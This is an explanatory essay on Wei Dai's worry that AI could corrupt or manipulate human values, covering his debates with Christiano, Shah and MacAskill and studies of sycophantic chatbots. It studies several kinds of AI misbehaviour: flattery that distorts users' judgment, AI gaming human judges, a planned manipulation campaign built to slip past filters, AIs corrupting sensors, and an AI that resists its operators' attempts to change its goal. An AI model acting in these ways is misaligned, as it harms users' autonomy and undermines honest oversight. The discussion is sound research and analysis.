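# Wei Dai's worry that AI will corrupt or manipulate human values

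## What it means for AI to corrupt human values

Value corruption is the proposed risk that advanced artificial intelligence could change what people want for the worse. Much research on AI safety aims at an aligned AI, meaning here one that tries to do what its user or operator wants. Value corruption could happen even if that research succeeds, because an AI that faithfully carries out every request may, by doing so, change what people go on to request. If later decisions about technology or government then follow these altered wishes, the future could go badly.

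Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety and philosophy, set out this worry in two short LessWrong posts in December 2018, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* (13 December) and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (16 December). In the first, Dai argued that designers should not start by assuming that humans are safe. Many known faults of AI systems probably have counterparts in people, and a design that ignores those counterparts may make them worse. Dai saw an opportunity as well as an obligation, since AI could also help people correct themselves through moral and philosophical reflection.

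*Two Neglected Problems* distinguishes between unintentional and intentional corruption. Corruption is unintentional when a helpful AI gives people powers, options or arguments that their values can't handle. It is intentional when someone uses AI to change other people's values for their own ends. The distinction matters for remedies because a well-meaning AI that understood the danger might avoid corrupting its own user, but its good intentions would not stop someone else's AI from trying to.

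### The analogy with machine failures

Dai's argument borrows two ideas from machine learning. A distributional shift occurs when a system encounters situations unlike those in which it was formed. A program that learned to spot pedestrians from daytime video may miss them at night, even though nobody has tampered with it. An adversarial example is an input found by search that makes a system give a badly wrong answer. For instance, someone can take a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly and search for small pixel changes that make it give the wrong label, while the picture looks the same to a person.

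Researchers disagree about why such inputs exist. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts one explanation, from Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, that classifiers rely on fine patterns, which predict the right label in ordinary pictures but which tiny changes can disrupt. This fits the essay's observation that an image made to fool one model often fools others, sometimes into the same wrong answer. If people shared weaknesses in this way, a manipulator would not have to find a new one for each person.

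Dai applies both ideas to the human value function, meaning whatever in a person judges some outcomes better than others. Dai suspects that this function makes sense only in a small range of possible situations and gives close to random answers outside it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that people behave badly on some inputs, but asked what the analogy adds, since the available remedies look quite different from those for security holes in machine learning. Dai answered that it changes the estimate of how much goes wrong. Dai had earlier thought of human failures as similar to software bugs that appear in rare edge cases. The analogy suggests instead that people behave sensibly only in a small range of cases and badly everywhere else, which calls for much more distrust.

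One of Dai's examples illustrates the small region. Someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that the game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Is it permissible to switch the game off? Does it help to save the game first, and does it still help if the player never means to resume it? What if identical creatures are living in other copies of the game across the galaxy? Dai put these questions to a reader who regarded gut feeling as the safety check on reflection, because it makes people recoil when a grand theory calls for killing a class of people. Gut feeling gives little guidance about the game. Leaving the game running isn't a safe default either, because if switching it off is permissible, the computer is using resources that could do more good elsewhere.

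Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who then wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, thought the analogy was weaker than it seems. He expected people's quick, intuitive value judgments to be horribly wrong outside present-day environments. But he argued that people can also reason explicitly and have some sense of what they do and don't know, which should let them notice when they are facing the human equivalent of an adversarial example.

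Dai replied that reasoning also has adversarial examples, which are arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. With enough time and friendly company, explicit reasoning might converge on correct judgments, though perhaps only for the few people who are especially good at it, and it can often go wrong along the way. Dai granted that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. The check fails when both err in the same direction, as in motivated thinking, or when confidence in one overrides the other. Even when the check works, it is unclear what someone confused about their values can safely do next. Dai suggested that Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults may be cases where people got past this check in others, and doubted that it would hold against a much stronger optimiser.

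Shah agreed on balance, but noted that explicit reasoning has generalised well to environments far outside the ancestral one, whereas image classifiers fail on pictures very close to those they learned from. That is good evidence that people cope with distributional shift better than the analogy implies. It is weaker evidence about adversarial search, because for nearly all of that history only other people, with roughly the same abilities as their targets, were searching for misleading arguments. Reasoning about values also differs from reasoning about facts, because a mistaken value need not produce a failure that people can learn from, as a badly designed bridge does when it falls down.

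### What makes a change of values a corruption

A commenter on *Two Neglected Problems* raised the more basic question of how human values could be mistaken at all. An image classifier is wrong when its label differs from what people see in the picture. Human values may be inconsistent and may change, but there seems to be no outside standard they could fail to match, since for the purposes of alignment they are the standard.

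Dai admitted to having no definitive answer and began from intuitions about arbitrariness. Values about familiar situations that a person learned in childhood, or values with a deep philosophical justification, seem less arbitrary than a value caused by a cosmic ray striking the brain. Values extrapolated at random to alien situations seem closer to the cosmic ray case. The commenter objected that a person faced with two utterly alien situations would be indifferent between them rather than rank them at random. Dai then refined the idea, arguing that people apply values to their mental models of the world and not directly to the world, so in a sufficiently strange situation the model-building fails before they can value anything. Model-building can presumably fail on adversarial examples too. Dai suggested that many ineffective charities succeed this way, by appealing to the part of the mind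 that estimates how much good an action does.

Another commenter argued that if people can never identify the cases in which their values misfire, the problem can't be solved, and if they can, their complete values never misfired in the first place. But identifying an error can take time, information and calm that a person lacks when choosing, so someone may act today on an argument they could see through next year.

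A workable definition needs that gap between now and later. Value drift is any change in values over time. Value corruption is a change in someone's values, or in how they reason about values, that makes them worse by a standard the person would accept on good reflection. Christiano disliked the word "corruption" because listeners tend to take it as a demand that values stay fixed, and because it suggests a clear line where there is a lot of uncertainty. Dai thought the first objection was a good one and noted that "drift" has the same problem. Drift as defined here is not always bad, since it includes most moral progress.

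The standard for good reflection depends on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about. Christiano would normally say that society's values will evolve and that people have preferences about how they evolve. Dai objected that this framing already takes a position in metaethics. The parallel claim about mathematics would be that mathematicians' beliefs will evolve and that mathematicians have preferences about how. Many mathematicians would answer that they want true beliefs, and that their preferences about method are only their best guesses at how to reach them. If there are moral truths, people are in the same position with their values, and even their preferences about how those values develop may be wrong.

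Dai thinks that describing the problem in terms of preferences makes it sound easier and less serious than it may be. If values are only preferences, an AI could follow a person's wishes about their own development without having to work out which values are right. Whatever values the future ends up serving would also still be somebody's, "so not all is lost". But if there are moral truths, a future devoted to the wrong values could be close to a total loss, even if its inhabitants are content.

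Christiano did not fully accept either half. He argued that people's preferences about how their values evolve are complicated and may depend on where the process ends up, and that people can be mistaken about them, much as an owner can be mistaken about what they want their robot to do. He added that moral truths might make matters easier by giving people something fixed against which to correct their changing opinions, which Dai conceded. Christiano then separated three things an AI might serve: what is in fact good, what the user wants in some idealised sense, and what the user wants right now in a narrow sense. He thought the first two come out fairly similar in practice. On that view, whether moral truths exist affects how much is at stake more than whether corruption is possible. The concept of corruption would be useless only for an AI that served the user's narrow wants of the moment,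 because the standard for judging a change of mind would change with it.

Suppose a sound argument persuades someone that animal suffering matters, and they stop eating meat. Their values have changed a great deal, but under this definition the change is drift rather than corruption if they would still accept the argument after hearing the best counterarguments. This is true whether the argument came from a friend or an AI.

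Among the harms AI could cause by accident, Dai lists options that some parts of human motivation cannot resist, such as more powerful versions of video game and social media addiction. An addict who plays all night and wishes they could stop has lost control over their behavior but still holds the value that makes them want to stop. Corruption in the strict sense begins later, if that wish fades or the person starts to reason about what matters in whatever way protects the habit.

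The hardest case is someone whom a flattering chatbot has talked into a cause. Even if the cause is good, praise is no evidence for it, and a person who has learned to trust whichever view earns praise now reasons worse about values. This is corruption under the definition, even when the conclusion is right. The natural test is whether they would keep the cause after learning how the flattery worked on them. Asking them will not settle it, because the influence may also have changed how they judge influences. Good reflection therefore has to happen in conditions that the suspected manipulator does not control. Cases like this have since become a subject of their own. LessWrong now files Adele Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI* and *How AI Manipulates* under the same heading as Dai's two posts.

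### Learning values before they change

Many alignment proposals have an AI learn what is good from people, by imitating them or by inferring their values from what they do and say. If an addictive product or a campaign of persuasion changes people's values before the AI learns from them, the AI learns the changed values and may then promote them very effectively.

Disagreement among people is an unreliable sign that their values have been corrupted. Shah at first read Dai as proposing that the AI should become suspicious once real people began to contradict one another in unfamiliar situations. Dai answered that it should not wait for that, because everyone could have been corrupted in the same direction. Another commenter pointed out a further problem with waiting, which is that once people and AIs live in one society, it becomes steadily harder to work out what people would have valued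 if the AIs had never existed.

Dai's remedy, which grew out of a hint from Vladimir Nesov, is to give the AI a final goal that refers to whatever a group of idealised humans would conclude after long reflection. An idealised human is a hypothetical version of a person who reflects in safe conditions. Dai's example is a computer emulation of a human brain in a familiar and supportive virtual environment, with other people for company and no powerful outsider able to reach it. Nobody has the computing power to run that reflection, so the designers would also tell the AI that, for now, learning from actual humans is a good means to the goal. The AI should start estimating the idealised humans' conclusions as early as it can. If real people later become corrupted, it may by then be able to stop depending on them and work out what to do directly from the final goal.

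Shah worried that people reasoning from a safe distance would lack experience that matters. Shah's example was the writer Christopher Hitchens, who thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique until he underwent it. Christiano replied that idealised humans could choose any experience they judged useful, and Dai added that they could do so when they were ready and at their own pace. Shah then withdrew the claim that real people would be more trustworthy.

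People in a safe environment would still have the same vulnerabilities as anyone else, and an emulation or prediction of a person may be inaccurate. Slepnev, another participant in these discussions, noted that idealised humans might conclude that they are probably in a simulation and behave differently as a result. Dai noted that they might favour themselves over the real people they stand in for. Because of these weaknesses, Dai has suggested that metaphilosophy may offer an even safer approach, if an AI could learn to do philosophy well for itself. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical reasoning is and which ways of doing it lead to true answers.

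The proposal also reduces the operators' control. To be safe from corrupted operators, the AI has to resist their attempts to change its final goal. But it would have trouble telling them apart from operators who had found a real mistake in that goal. Dai saw a tension between this resistance and corrigibility, an AI's readiness to accept correction. Christiano answered that an AI can be corrigible by idealised humans instead of by whoever is operating it, which helps only as far as the idealisation is sound.

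### A problem that is hard to see

Seven years after the two posts, Dai (2025) tried to explain why some dangers stay neglected in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. Company leaders and policymakers can readily understand a legible problem, so they are unlikely to release an AI while the problem is unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure or falls in a common blind spot, so they may release the AI without noticing it. Dai concluded that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it. A commenter doubted that leaders stop for problems they can see, and pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had its "MechaHitler" episode. If the commenter is right, explaining value corruption clearly to those in charge would help less than Dai supposes.

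On 9 November 2025, Dai published a list of problems after years of trying to make them easier to see. Some had become more legible by then, while others remained obscure to many of the people who matter. The list still includes the corruption of values under the heading of human-AI safety, with entries for intentional and unintentional manipulation of humans by AI. Another entry covers the effect of power that AI might one day give people, for example over space colonies or vast virtual worlds. Dai leaves open whether such power would corrupt people's values or reveal a dismaying nature they had all along.

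## How helpful AI could corrupt values by accident

Dai's second 2018 post describes four ways in which a well-meaning AI might corrupt its user's values.

AI could give people so much power, or put them in such unfamiliar situations, that their moral development can't keep up. Suppose an assistant finds a cheap way to run copies of a human mind, and its user orders a thousand copies to staff a business. The owner has to decide whether it is acceptable to pause a copy overnight, or to edit out a copy's longing for its family. There are no customs for these decisions and the business is about to open, so the owner does whatever is convenient. The habits formed in that first year then become the intuitions from which later owners reason.

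AI may give people new options that are irresistible to part of their motivation. Suppose a lonely man asks for and gets a companion program that is never tired or cross. After a year he finds his old friends tedious, which he may notice and regret. After five years he no longer thinks friendship involves putting up with people, and he no longer regrets the change.

A helpful AI will also try to find out what its user likes best, and Dai pointed out that this can amount to searching for flaws in the user's values. Suppose a donor asks an AI for the charity project she would most want to fund, and one plan in a thousand has some feature, such as a founder with a touching story, that makes a poor project look wonderful to her. If the AI shows her ten plans, there is about a 1% chance that any of them has the feature. If it drafts 10,000 and predicts her reaction to each, about ten will have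 it, and those ten will probably rank highest, even though the AI never tried to deceive her. One bad donation is only a mistake, but her values are corrupted if she learns from a series of such projects what good work looks like.

Finally, the AI may produce moral arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. Suppose the trustees of a foundation ask whose welfare its money should serve, and their AI assistant argues in good faith that only beings who can make long-term plans matter. None of the trustees can find the flaw, so they rewrite the charter and from then on appoint only people who agree with the new one.

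### Signs in ordinary use

These cases are invented, but researchers have started to look for milder effects among people who use chatbots now. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues used automated classifiers on about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for several risks, including value judgment distortion, in which a user ends up with judgments about what is right or important that are not authentically their own. This could happen if the assistant ruled on whose needs should come first in the user's marriage, for example. They found severe potential for it in roughly 1 in 2,100 conversations, or about 700 in total. This figure is a rate of risky conversations, and classifying a single conversation can't show whether the user's values changed afterwards.

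Myra Cheng and colleagues tested effects on people more directly in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. The experiments measured attitudes soon after the conversation, so they don't show whether the change lasts.

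Participants in one study rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality, and Claude's users in the other gave higher approval to conversations with more potential to disempower them. A company that trains its assistant on user approval would therefore be doing something like the donor's search, using the reactions of millions of people.

### When technology outruns wisdom

Dai granted that new addictions and other dangerous inventions would arrive even without AI, but argued that AI will by default speed up their development more than it speeds up the understanding of how to handle them safely.

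This worry is about differential intellectual progress, a term that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon used in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) for giving intellectual progress that reduces risk priority over progress that increases it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier proposed something similar for the order in which people develop technologies. Dai fears that AI will instead bring the progress that increases risk first.

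Suppose AI makes technology advance ten times faster and moral learning twice as fast. A decade then brings 100 years' worth of new situations but only 20 years' worth of moral learning. People would be learning faster than any earlier generation and would still end the decade 80 years behind. If moral learning also sped up tenfold, there would be no gap by this count, however strange the decade was. But more thinking may not be enough to speed up moral learning that much, because part of it seems to come from children who grow up under new conditions and judge them afresh, and ten calendar years are less than half a generation.

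Dai thinks wisdom could lag behind technology even if the same AIs work on both. He pictures a philosophical problem as a tree of arguments, objections and replies that grows exponentially. Nobody knows how much of the tree one has to explore before the answer is clear, and philosophers who have read the same literature still disagree. AI can extend the tree quickly, but it may choose the wrong branches or write more than anyone can read in the time available. If new technology meanwhile makes the questions urgent, many people will be tempted to let the AI decide. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, notes that journals already receive significant numbers of AI-generated papers of dubious quality, though he also expects AI systems to drive much of the field's research and welcomes this.

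Dai also blames companies for having almost no professional philosophers to oversee or advise their alignment teams, which Dai compares to building a particle collider with engineers and no physicists. The aims of alignment may also conflict with making AI good at philosophy. According to *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, an AI that was good at philosophy would seemingly have moral uncertainty of its own and try to keep its options open, instead of blindly serving what people want. One reader objected that this treats AI systems as natural agents with a stake of their own, and that designers might be able to avoid building them that way.

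In June 2026 the research group Forethought interviewed Dai for its podcast. One topic was whether this lag is inevitable in AIs themselves, so that their philosophical and strategic competence must fall dangerously behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. Dai has pointed out elsewhere that AI could plausibly speed up philosophy much more than science and technology, because those may have to wait for experimental results, while philosophy and strategy seemingly don't. Dai was unsure what follows from this, but if it is right, the lag may be avoidable, and the numbers in the example above could be the wrong way round.

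The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same point. Solving a puzzle in decision theory doesn't require a laboratory, so progress could be quick once there are many capable AIs. Evolution didn't select people for true philosophical beliefs, yet they acquired some as a by-product of general intelligence, and AIs might too. The essay gives a probability of about 60% that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

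Philosophy is faster because it doesn't rely on experiments, but this also means no experiment will expose a mistake. Bentham's Bulldog considers two ways to deal with this. In the first, philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, the best of these AIs grade the next generation, and so on. This depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, and it fails if equally skilled reasoners reach different conclusions. In the second, proposed by the researcher Carl Shulman, developers train AIs to reason by different methods, see which method does best on questions with checkable answers, and then trust it on the rest. This fails if getting morality right depends on starting from the right intuitions. On another episode of the Forethought podcast, the host, Fin Moorhouse, doubted that letting AIs evaluate themselves recursively, as in the first approach, works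 well enough.

*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes a prototype tool called Pensatura, which records each argument's premises and the objections to it, and uses the proof checker Lean on arguments it can formalise. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but it would not have helped the foundation's trustees if their argument was valid and one of its premises was false.

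### How large is the risk?

In a 2018 discussion of how Christiano defined alignment, Dai estimated two existential risks from AI, meaning risks of permanently losing most of what the future could be worth. The risk that a well-motivated AI corrupts human values seemed to Dai comparable to the risk from a badly motivated one. Dai put both above 20% if superhuman AI arrives within 20 subjective years, which are counted by how much thinking and change they contain.

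Christiano asked for the positive argument behind such a high figure and then reconstructed one himself:

1. The values people pursue may be very sensitive to changes in their environment. Perhaps values withstand the kinds of change that have occurred naturally but not new kinds.
2. If so, the change within a single generation might be enough to halve the value of the future.
3. There is perhaps a 50% chance that AI will accelerate the changes that cause drift radically more than it accelerates the understanding of how to prevent them.
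4. How well people understand prevention may have a large effect on how much drift occurs.
5. What people know when they develop AI therefore matters a great deal, because several generations' worth of drift could take place before anyone improves on it.
6. Present understanding may be poor, and there may be a realistic prospect of making it much better.

He remarked that a story like this is "kind of conjunctive", since it needs many things to all be true. If each of the six steps independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance of all six would be about 26%. That would still be a considerable risk, but it falls quickly for anyone who doubts a step or two, and at 60% per step it is under 5%.

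Christiano judged that work on the problem would have roughly a tenth of the impact of work on AI motivation, for two main reasons. One was that people who care about drift already have a fairly good idea of how to avoid it, provided that alignment works. They can separate the development of their values from the events that drive competition, which he later called decoupling. The other was that the main obstacle is people's attitudes rather than a lack of understanding. Most people don't care about averting drift and don't think carefully about how their preferences change, and he called trying to alter that "a huge morass".

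Dai couldn't see how the second reason fitted with a small estimate of the loss, because more should go wrong if most people are careless about their values. The two views are compatible if Christiano meant that a large loss might occur but researchers could do little about it, since their impact depends on both the size of the loss and how much of it they can prevent. Dai and Christiano hardly differ on the facts about people. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai likewise says that the vast majority don't care about working out what is right by careful philosophical reasoning, and play status games instead. For Dai this raises the standard for a solution, which would seem to require a breakthrough in metaphilosophy so convincing that everyone ends up accepting the same way to reflect on values.

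Dai and Christiano also nearly agreed on how many researchers should work on value corruption. Dai counted about twenty full-time researchers on AI motivation and none on value corruption, and suggested that value corruption deserved at least two even if the risk were ten times smaller. Christiano thought ten to one was about the right ratio.

### Decoupling

Christiano set out decoupling more fully in 2021. He uses "competition" for activities like making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars, and "deliberation" for figuring out what one wants, learning from others and settling disagreements. Competition pushes people to adopt whatever ideas help them win, and he worried that it would speed up as AI systems began to compete on people's behalf.

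In his example, Alice and Bob are rivals. Without AI, they might compete now and deliberate later, but years of struggle would change who they are. With aligned AI, each could leave the competing to a system that earns money, fights if necessary and keeps its owner safe. Alice and Bob could then take as long as they liked to decide what they want, and afterwards tell their AIs how to use any influence the AIs had gained. If the AIs shield them well enough, the competition has little effect on their conclusions.

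Christiano admitted that persuasion undermines this division. Alice and Bob need to talk because each knows things the other doesn't and contact with other people helps keep them sane. But talking also lets each influence the other by leaving things out or playing on fears. Christiano didn't think alignment addressed this and wasn't sure any clean answer existed. Alice and Bob could deliberate apart for a very long time, but then each might come back as an adversary. They could agree early on to avoid some kinds of manipulation, though Dai observed that almost nobody was studying how to define manipulation for such an agreement or how to enforce one.

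Decoupling also works better against some of Dai's four routes than others. It would hold off a flood of new technology until people felt ready for it. But the donor's search and the trustees' bad argument both arise during deliberation, when someone sincerely asks an AI for help in thinking, even if no rival is involved.

Dai also doubted that people deliberate well when nothing depends on it. He argued that present standards of reasoning came out of the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies that adopted them could conquer or outcompete others. Without that pressure, beliefs might drift at random like fashions in clothing, since people hold them partly to signal loyalty or intelligence. Christiano had already conceded that competition usefully checks badly mistaken groups and that losing it was scary, but he saw little empirical support for the idea of widespread, permanent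 backsliding. Dai replied that direct evidence about the far future is hard to get, and he pointed to backsliding under way at the time, including friends who could not be talked out of believing that the 2020 US election was stolen.

Their estimates still differed widely. Dai expected failures of deliberation to lose well over half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that 10% would be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% to harder ones. His main concern was that someone might use AI to lock in a poor view, and he leaned towards restricting some kinds of binding commitment. Even so, he now considered value lost to bad deliberation comparable in importance to AI alignment, with ten to a hundred times less investment. That category is broader than the one he had marked down to a tenth in 2018, so he may not have changed his mind.

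### Would a long pause help?

If wisdom develops too slowly, another remedy is to hold back the technology. In a later exchange with the philosopher William MacAskill, Dai said that some risks other than an AI takeover probably can't be reduced to an acceptable level without a long pause in AI development, perhaps several decades.

MacAskill also favoured slowing down, but he objected to treating an acceptable level as the goal. He would instead ask how much each extra stretch of time improves the outcome. If returns are logarithmic, every doubling of the time brings the same gain, so going from six months to a year helps as much as going from one decade to two, and is far easier to achieve. He thought real returns probably diminish even faster, because the gain from solving a problem is limited and a short delay already keeps people from being taken by surprise.

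Dai answered that returns can increase when several problems all need solving, and offered a formula to compare:

f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10)

One can read x as the length of a pause in years and f(x) as the chance of solving a single problem by the end of it. The chance of failure starts at one half and halves every ten years. If a good future requires solving four such problems, and success on each is independent of the others, the chance of solving all four is f(x)⁴.

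| Years of pause | One problem | Four problems, all needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.59 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

For one problem, each decade adds half as much as the one before. For four, the second decade adds slightly more than the first (0.27 versus 0.25), so stopping after ten years would miss the most productive decade. The third adds only 0.19. Returns increase for longer when there are more problems, and with sixteen they would keep increasing for the first thirty years. If the problems are connected, so that one breakthrough in metaphilosophy settles most of them, the combined curve looks more like that of a single problem.

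The formula also assumes that progress takes decades, and this assumption matters more than the number of problems. Even with a single problem, going from ten years to twenty gains about eight times as much as going from six months to a year, whereas the two gains are equal on MacAskill's logarithmic curve. Someone who expects AI to do decades of philosophy in a few months will find a short pause much more attractive than the table makes it look.

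Dai had two further reasons to expect increasing returns. Successive generations of people with artificially enhanced intelligence could speed up the work during a long pause. There may also be a threshold at which humanity understands enough to make a good decision about AI, in which case the last bit of progress needed to reach it is the most valuable. Dai added that the case for a pause didn't logically depend on whether returns increase.

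MacAskill saw much to do besides slowing down. He suggested that developers could train AIs for these problems months earlier than they otherwise would, and that governments could arrange for the most important decision-makers to hear the results. Dai thought this could backfire badly. For now, people can measure progress on such problems only by human judgment, and gaming that judgment may be easier for an AI than making real progress. Researchers who use language models as judges in training apparently run into the same problem constantly. An AI trained to impress philosophers would search for whatever impresses them, as the donor's assistant did, and leaders might have good reason not to trust its conclusions.

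Weinberg (2026), in *Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?*, describes a report by a working group led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, which concludes that a pause of at least a decade is feasible. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and would gradually replace existing ones with chips that can only run approved models. The finding assumes that leaders already want to pause, provided they can be confident that others are pausing too or that someone would soon detect cheating. It therefore doesn't answer Christiano's second objection, since leaders who don't care about value drift won't pause to prevent it.

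Another participant asked Dai how best to spend a billion dollars on AI labour if AI development isn't paused. Dai put good strategic advice ahead of philosophy, because people could ask an AI with sound strategic judgment what else to do with the money. That still depends on whether people can trust the advice and all get the same advice. Dai wondered how Grok answers philosophical questions from Elon Musk, whose company built it.

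## Why manipulating values may be easier than defending them

Even someone with a well-meaning AI adviser will hear from other people's AIs, and some of their owners will gain by changing what that person values. This is Dai's second problem. The argument that manipulators will have the upper hand has five steps:

1. Many capable AIs will exist at once. Some will serve other owners, and some may serve nobody.
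2. An owner can gain by shifting other people's values in a convenient direction, even if those people lose more than the owner gains.
3. Success at manipulation is easy to measure. The owner checks whether the target has accepted the new value or started to act on it.
4. Nobody can say exactly how manipulation differs from useful information or honest discussion, so success at defence is hard to measure.
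5. Developers find it easier to train AIs on goals they can measure, so attack will tend to run ahead of defence.

Suppose a meat company wants fewer people to worry about animals. Its AI chats with 100,000 customers, and sales records show which conversations led people to buy more meat. The company can use those records to score each conversation and train its AI to score higher, even if nobody understands why some conversations work. One customer has her own AI to protect her. After a long chat with the company's AI, she thinks chickens matter less than she had believed. Her AI should have blocked the chat if the argument was a trick, but if it was sound, blocking it would have kept her from learning something. No record shows which it was, so the developers of her AI have no score to train on.

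The third step holds best when the goal is a quick result. A movement that wants lifelong believers would have to wait decades to find out whether it had succeeded. But AI persuasion already works well over short periods. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes experiments in which AI systems were more persuasive than human experts.

### The advantage of a closed mind

One defence is to cut off all outside contact, even with friends and family, because other people's AIs may be using them as mouthpieces. Dai thought such isolation would badly harm a person's moral development.

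Some people lose much less than others by isolating themselves. In one of Dai's examples, someone who is certain that only the glory of their god matters sees no need for further moral development. They can tell their AI to block any message that might change their values, and in their own view they lose nothing. Someone who suspects that their values are incomplete can't give that instruction, because they want to hear good arguments. Fixed values also make it easier to manipulate others, since an AI with one simple goal has a precise target to convert people to.

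Dai admitted that he might be willing to manipulate someone whose values were very likely wrong, especially if that person was trying to do the same to him. The second step therefore doesn't require malicious people, since even those who worry about value corruption may practise it on people they think are badly mistaken.

A commenter saw this as one case of a more general problem: powerful AIs may do harm by competing, even if each serves its owner faithfully. The commenter asked why Dai singled out values rather than, for instance, an arms race. Dai agreed that cooperation might solve the general problem, for example if AIs found a secure way to merge into one system that serves all their owners. But he expected the terms of a merger to reflect how much power each side had beforehand, and a contest over values takes power away from people whose values are complicated and who are unsure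 about them.

Suppose two camps are the same size, one with fixed values and one open to argument. Each year manipulation converts 2% of the open camp, and nobody moves the other way. If a merger gives each camp a say in proportion to its numbers, the open camp would get half the say by merging today but only a third by merging in twenty years. It should want an early deal. But the fixed camp can make the same calculation, so it has reason to demand more than half now.

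### Can a filter recognise manipulation?

In a 2021 story by Christiano about how AI might go wrong, people keep adding sensors and automated auditors to catch AIs that cheat, until nobody understands the whole system and the AIs corrupt the sensors. Dai asked why these people hadn't gone collectively insane much earlier, with nations, political factions and individuals all targeting one another with AI-powered propaganda. Christiano replied that the AIs in the story were still aligned enough to defend people against the propaganda, so most people would never see the dangerous material.

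Dai couldn't see how that would work unless people retreated into bubbles with a few trusted humans and AIs. Christiano compared it to protecting people from bullets, in that attackers usually can't force someone to see information. People would ignore strangers, and automated systems would read most messages first and warn the recipient about their intended effect. Reputation systems would record who was safe to talk to. Senders would often have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm, making attacks costly even if defenders caught only a few, or caught them late. Christiano expected the most easily manipulated people to lose their influence over the future for a while, though he thought many would regain it through states that cared about their welfare.

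Deposits and liability still require someone to establish eventually that a message did harm, which is difficult if the message changed the victim's idea of harm. Christiano argued mainly that if an attacker can tell that a message will probably make someone act for a reason they wouldn't endorse, an equally capable defender can tell too. This is clearest when the attacker generates many messages and picks the one most likely to succeed, because the defender can make the same forecast. The argument partly answers the fourth step, since the defender can use that forecast even without a general definition of manipulation. Christiano thought the problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with but didn't look especially hard in principle, and he compared it to computer security.

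Dai then described an attack designed to get past such a filter. Someone tells an AI to talk to Christiano in their name, perhaps for years, and to maximise the chance that he adopts some ideology and spreads it to his friends, while keeping the risk that his filters will notice low. To anyone watching, this would look like a normal conversation about ethics. Christiano suggested that the filter could explain the error if the attack relied on a false claim, or help him follow his own policy on threats if it relied on a threat. Dai answered that the false claim might be a philosophical one, and that without a solution to metaphilosophy, Christiano and his AI might both be unable to find the error.

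Shah proposed a more modest filter in another exchange with Dai. The AI could warn its user that a different letter would have convinced them of the opposite, and ask whether they still wanted to read this one. Dai objected that people also fall for bad counterarguments, so the warning would apply to almost everything. If the AI offered persuasive counterarguments, friends might stop sending their ideas because they feared it would convince the recipient of the opposite view.

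### What a well-informed defender can do

Christiano worked through a simple case with three quantities:

- X is the judgment a person would reach through ideal deliberation.
- X′ is the judgment they actually reach, in a society where other people influence them.
- X″ is their AI's best guess at X, which it forms partly by observing X′ and then acts on.

An attacker sends a message to distort X′ and hopes that X″ will follow.

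Suppose the person is judging how much animals' interests matter, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that their verdict would be a fair guide to X if nobody interfered. They would have settled on 60, but the attacker's message lowers their verdict to 40. An AI that has information about the message and its effect adds the 20 points back, so X″ stays at 60. If the message affects people unpredictably, the AI treats the verdict as weaker evidence and relies more on its prior information.

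The general reason is that the AI's best guess already takes account of everything it knows. If the AI could foresee that the next message would, on average, lower its guess, it should lower the guess now. An attacker who knows no more than the AI can't foresee the direction either, but a better-informed attacker can. For example, if the AI wrongly believes that the message takes only 5 points off the verdict, it corrects the verdict to 45, and the attacker has moved the AI's guess by 15 points.

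This protects what the AI does. It doesn't repair the person, who still believes 40 and may vote or teach their children accordingly.

Christiano listed several complications. Nobody has defined ideal deliberation, so nobody can say exactly what X is. A corrigible AI also defers to its user differently from one that treats the user's judgment merely as evidence. And other people's behaviour is evidence about X too, which an attacker could exploit if they know more about those people than the defender does. Christiano guessed that this last complication was behind Dai's worry.

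He pictured an attacker who drafts several replies that a sincere person might write, and sends the one that pushes the target furthest towards the desired conclusion. Each reply looks natural, but the errors add up. Christiano argued that after a few replies the defender would notice that they all pushed the same way. A rough calculation supports him. Suppose honest replies move the target towards or away from that conclusion at random, with a standard deviation of one unit. The most persuasive of ten drafts moves the target about 1.5 units towards it on average. After twenty replies the attacker has moved the target about 31 units, whereas an honest conversation would usually have moved them less than 9 in either direction.

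But honest replies also push steadily one way when one side has the better case. Christiano acknowledged that a defender never sees the drafts an attacker threw away, and so may be unable to tell a suspicious run of persuasive replies from one that the evidence justifies. He thought this could happen only when the right conclusion depends on things that other people know but the user and their AI don't. That may be common in ethics, since people discuss it partly to learn what others have noticed.

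### Two ways to lock in a mistake

Before Christiano explained his filter, Dai tried to imagine one. It would model what an uncompromised Dai might say and treat anything unusual as a sign that an AI had manipulated him. But people also change their minds for good reasons. If Dai reached an unexpected moral view, his own AI might warn him that mentioning it to Christiano would raise his risk of being blocked. He might then keep quiet, and so might everyone else with a new idea. Moral progress would depend on what the filters predicted people would think. A bad filter would also be hard to fix, because anyone who proposed a better one might be an attacker trying to weaken it.

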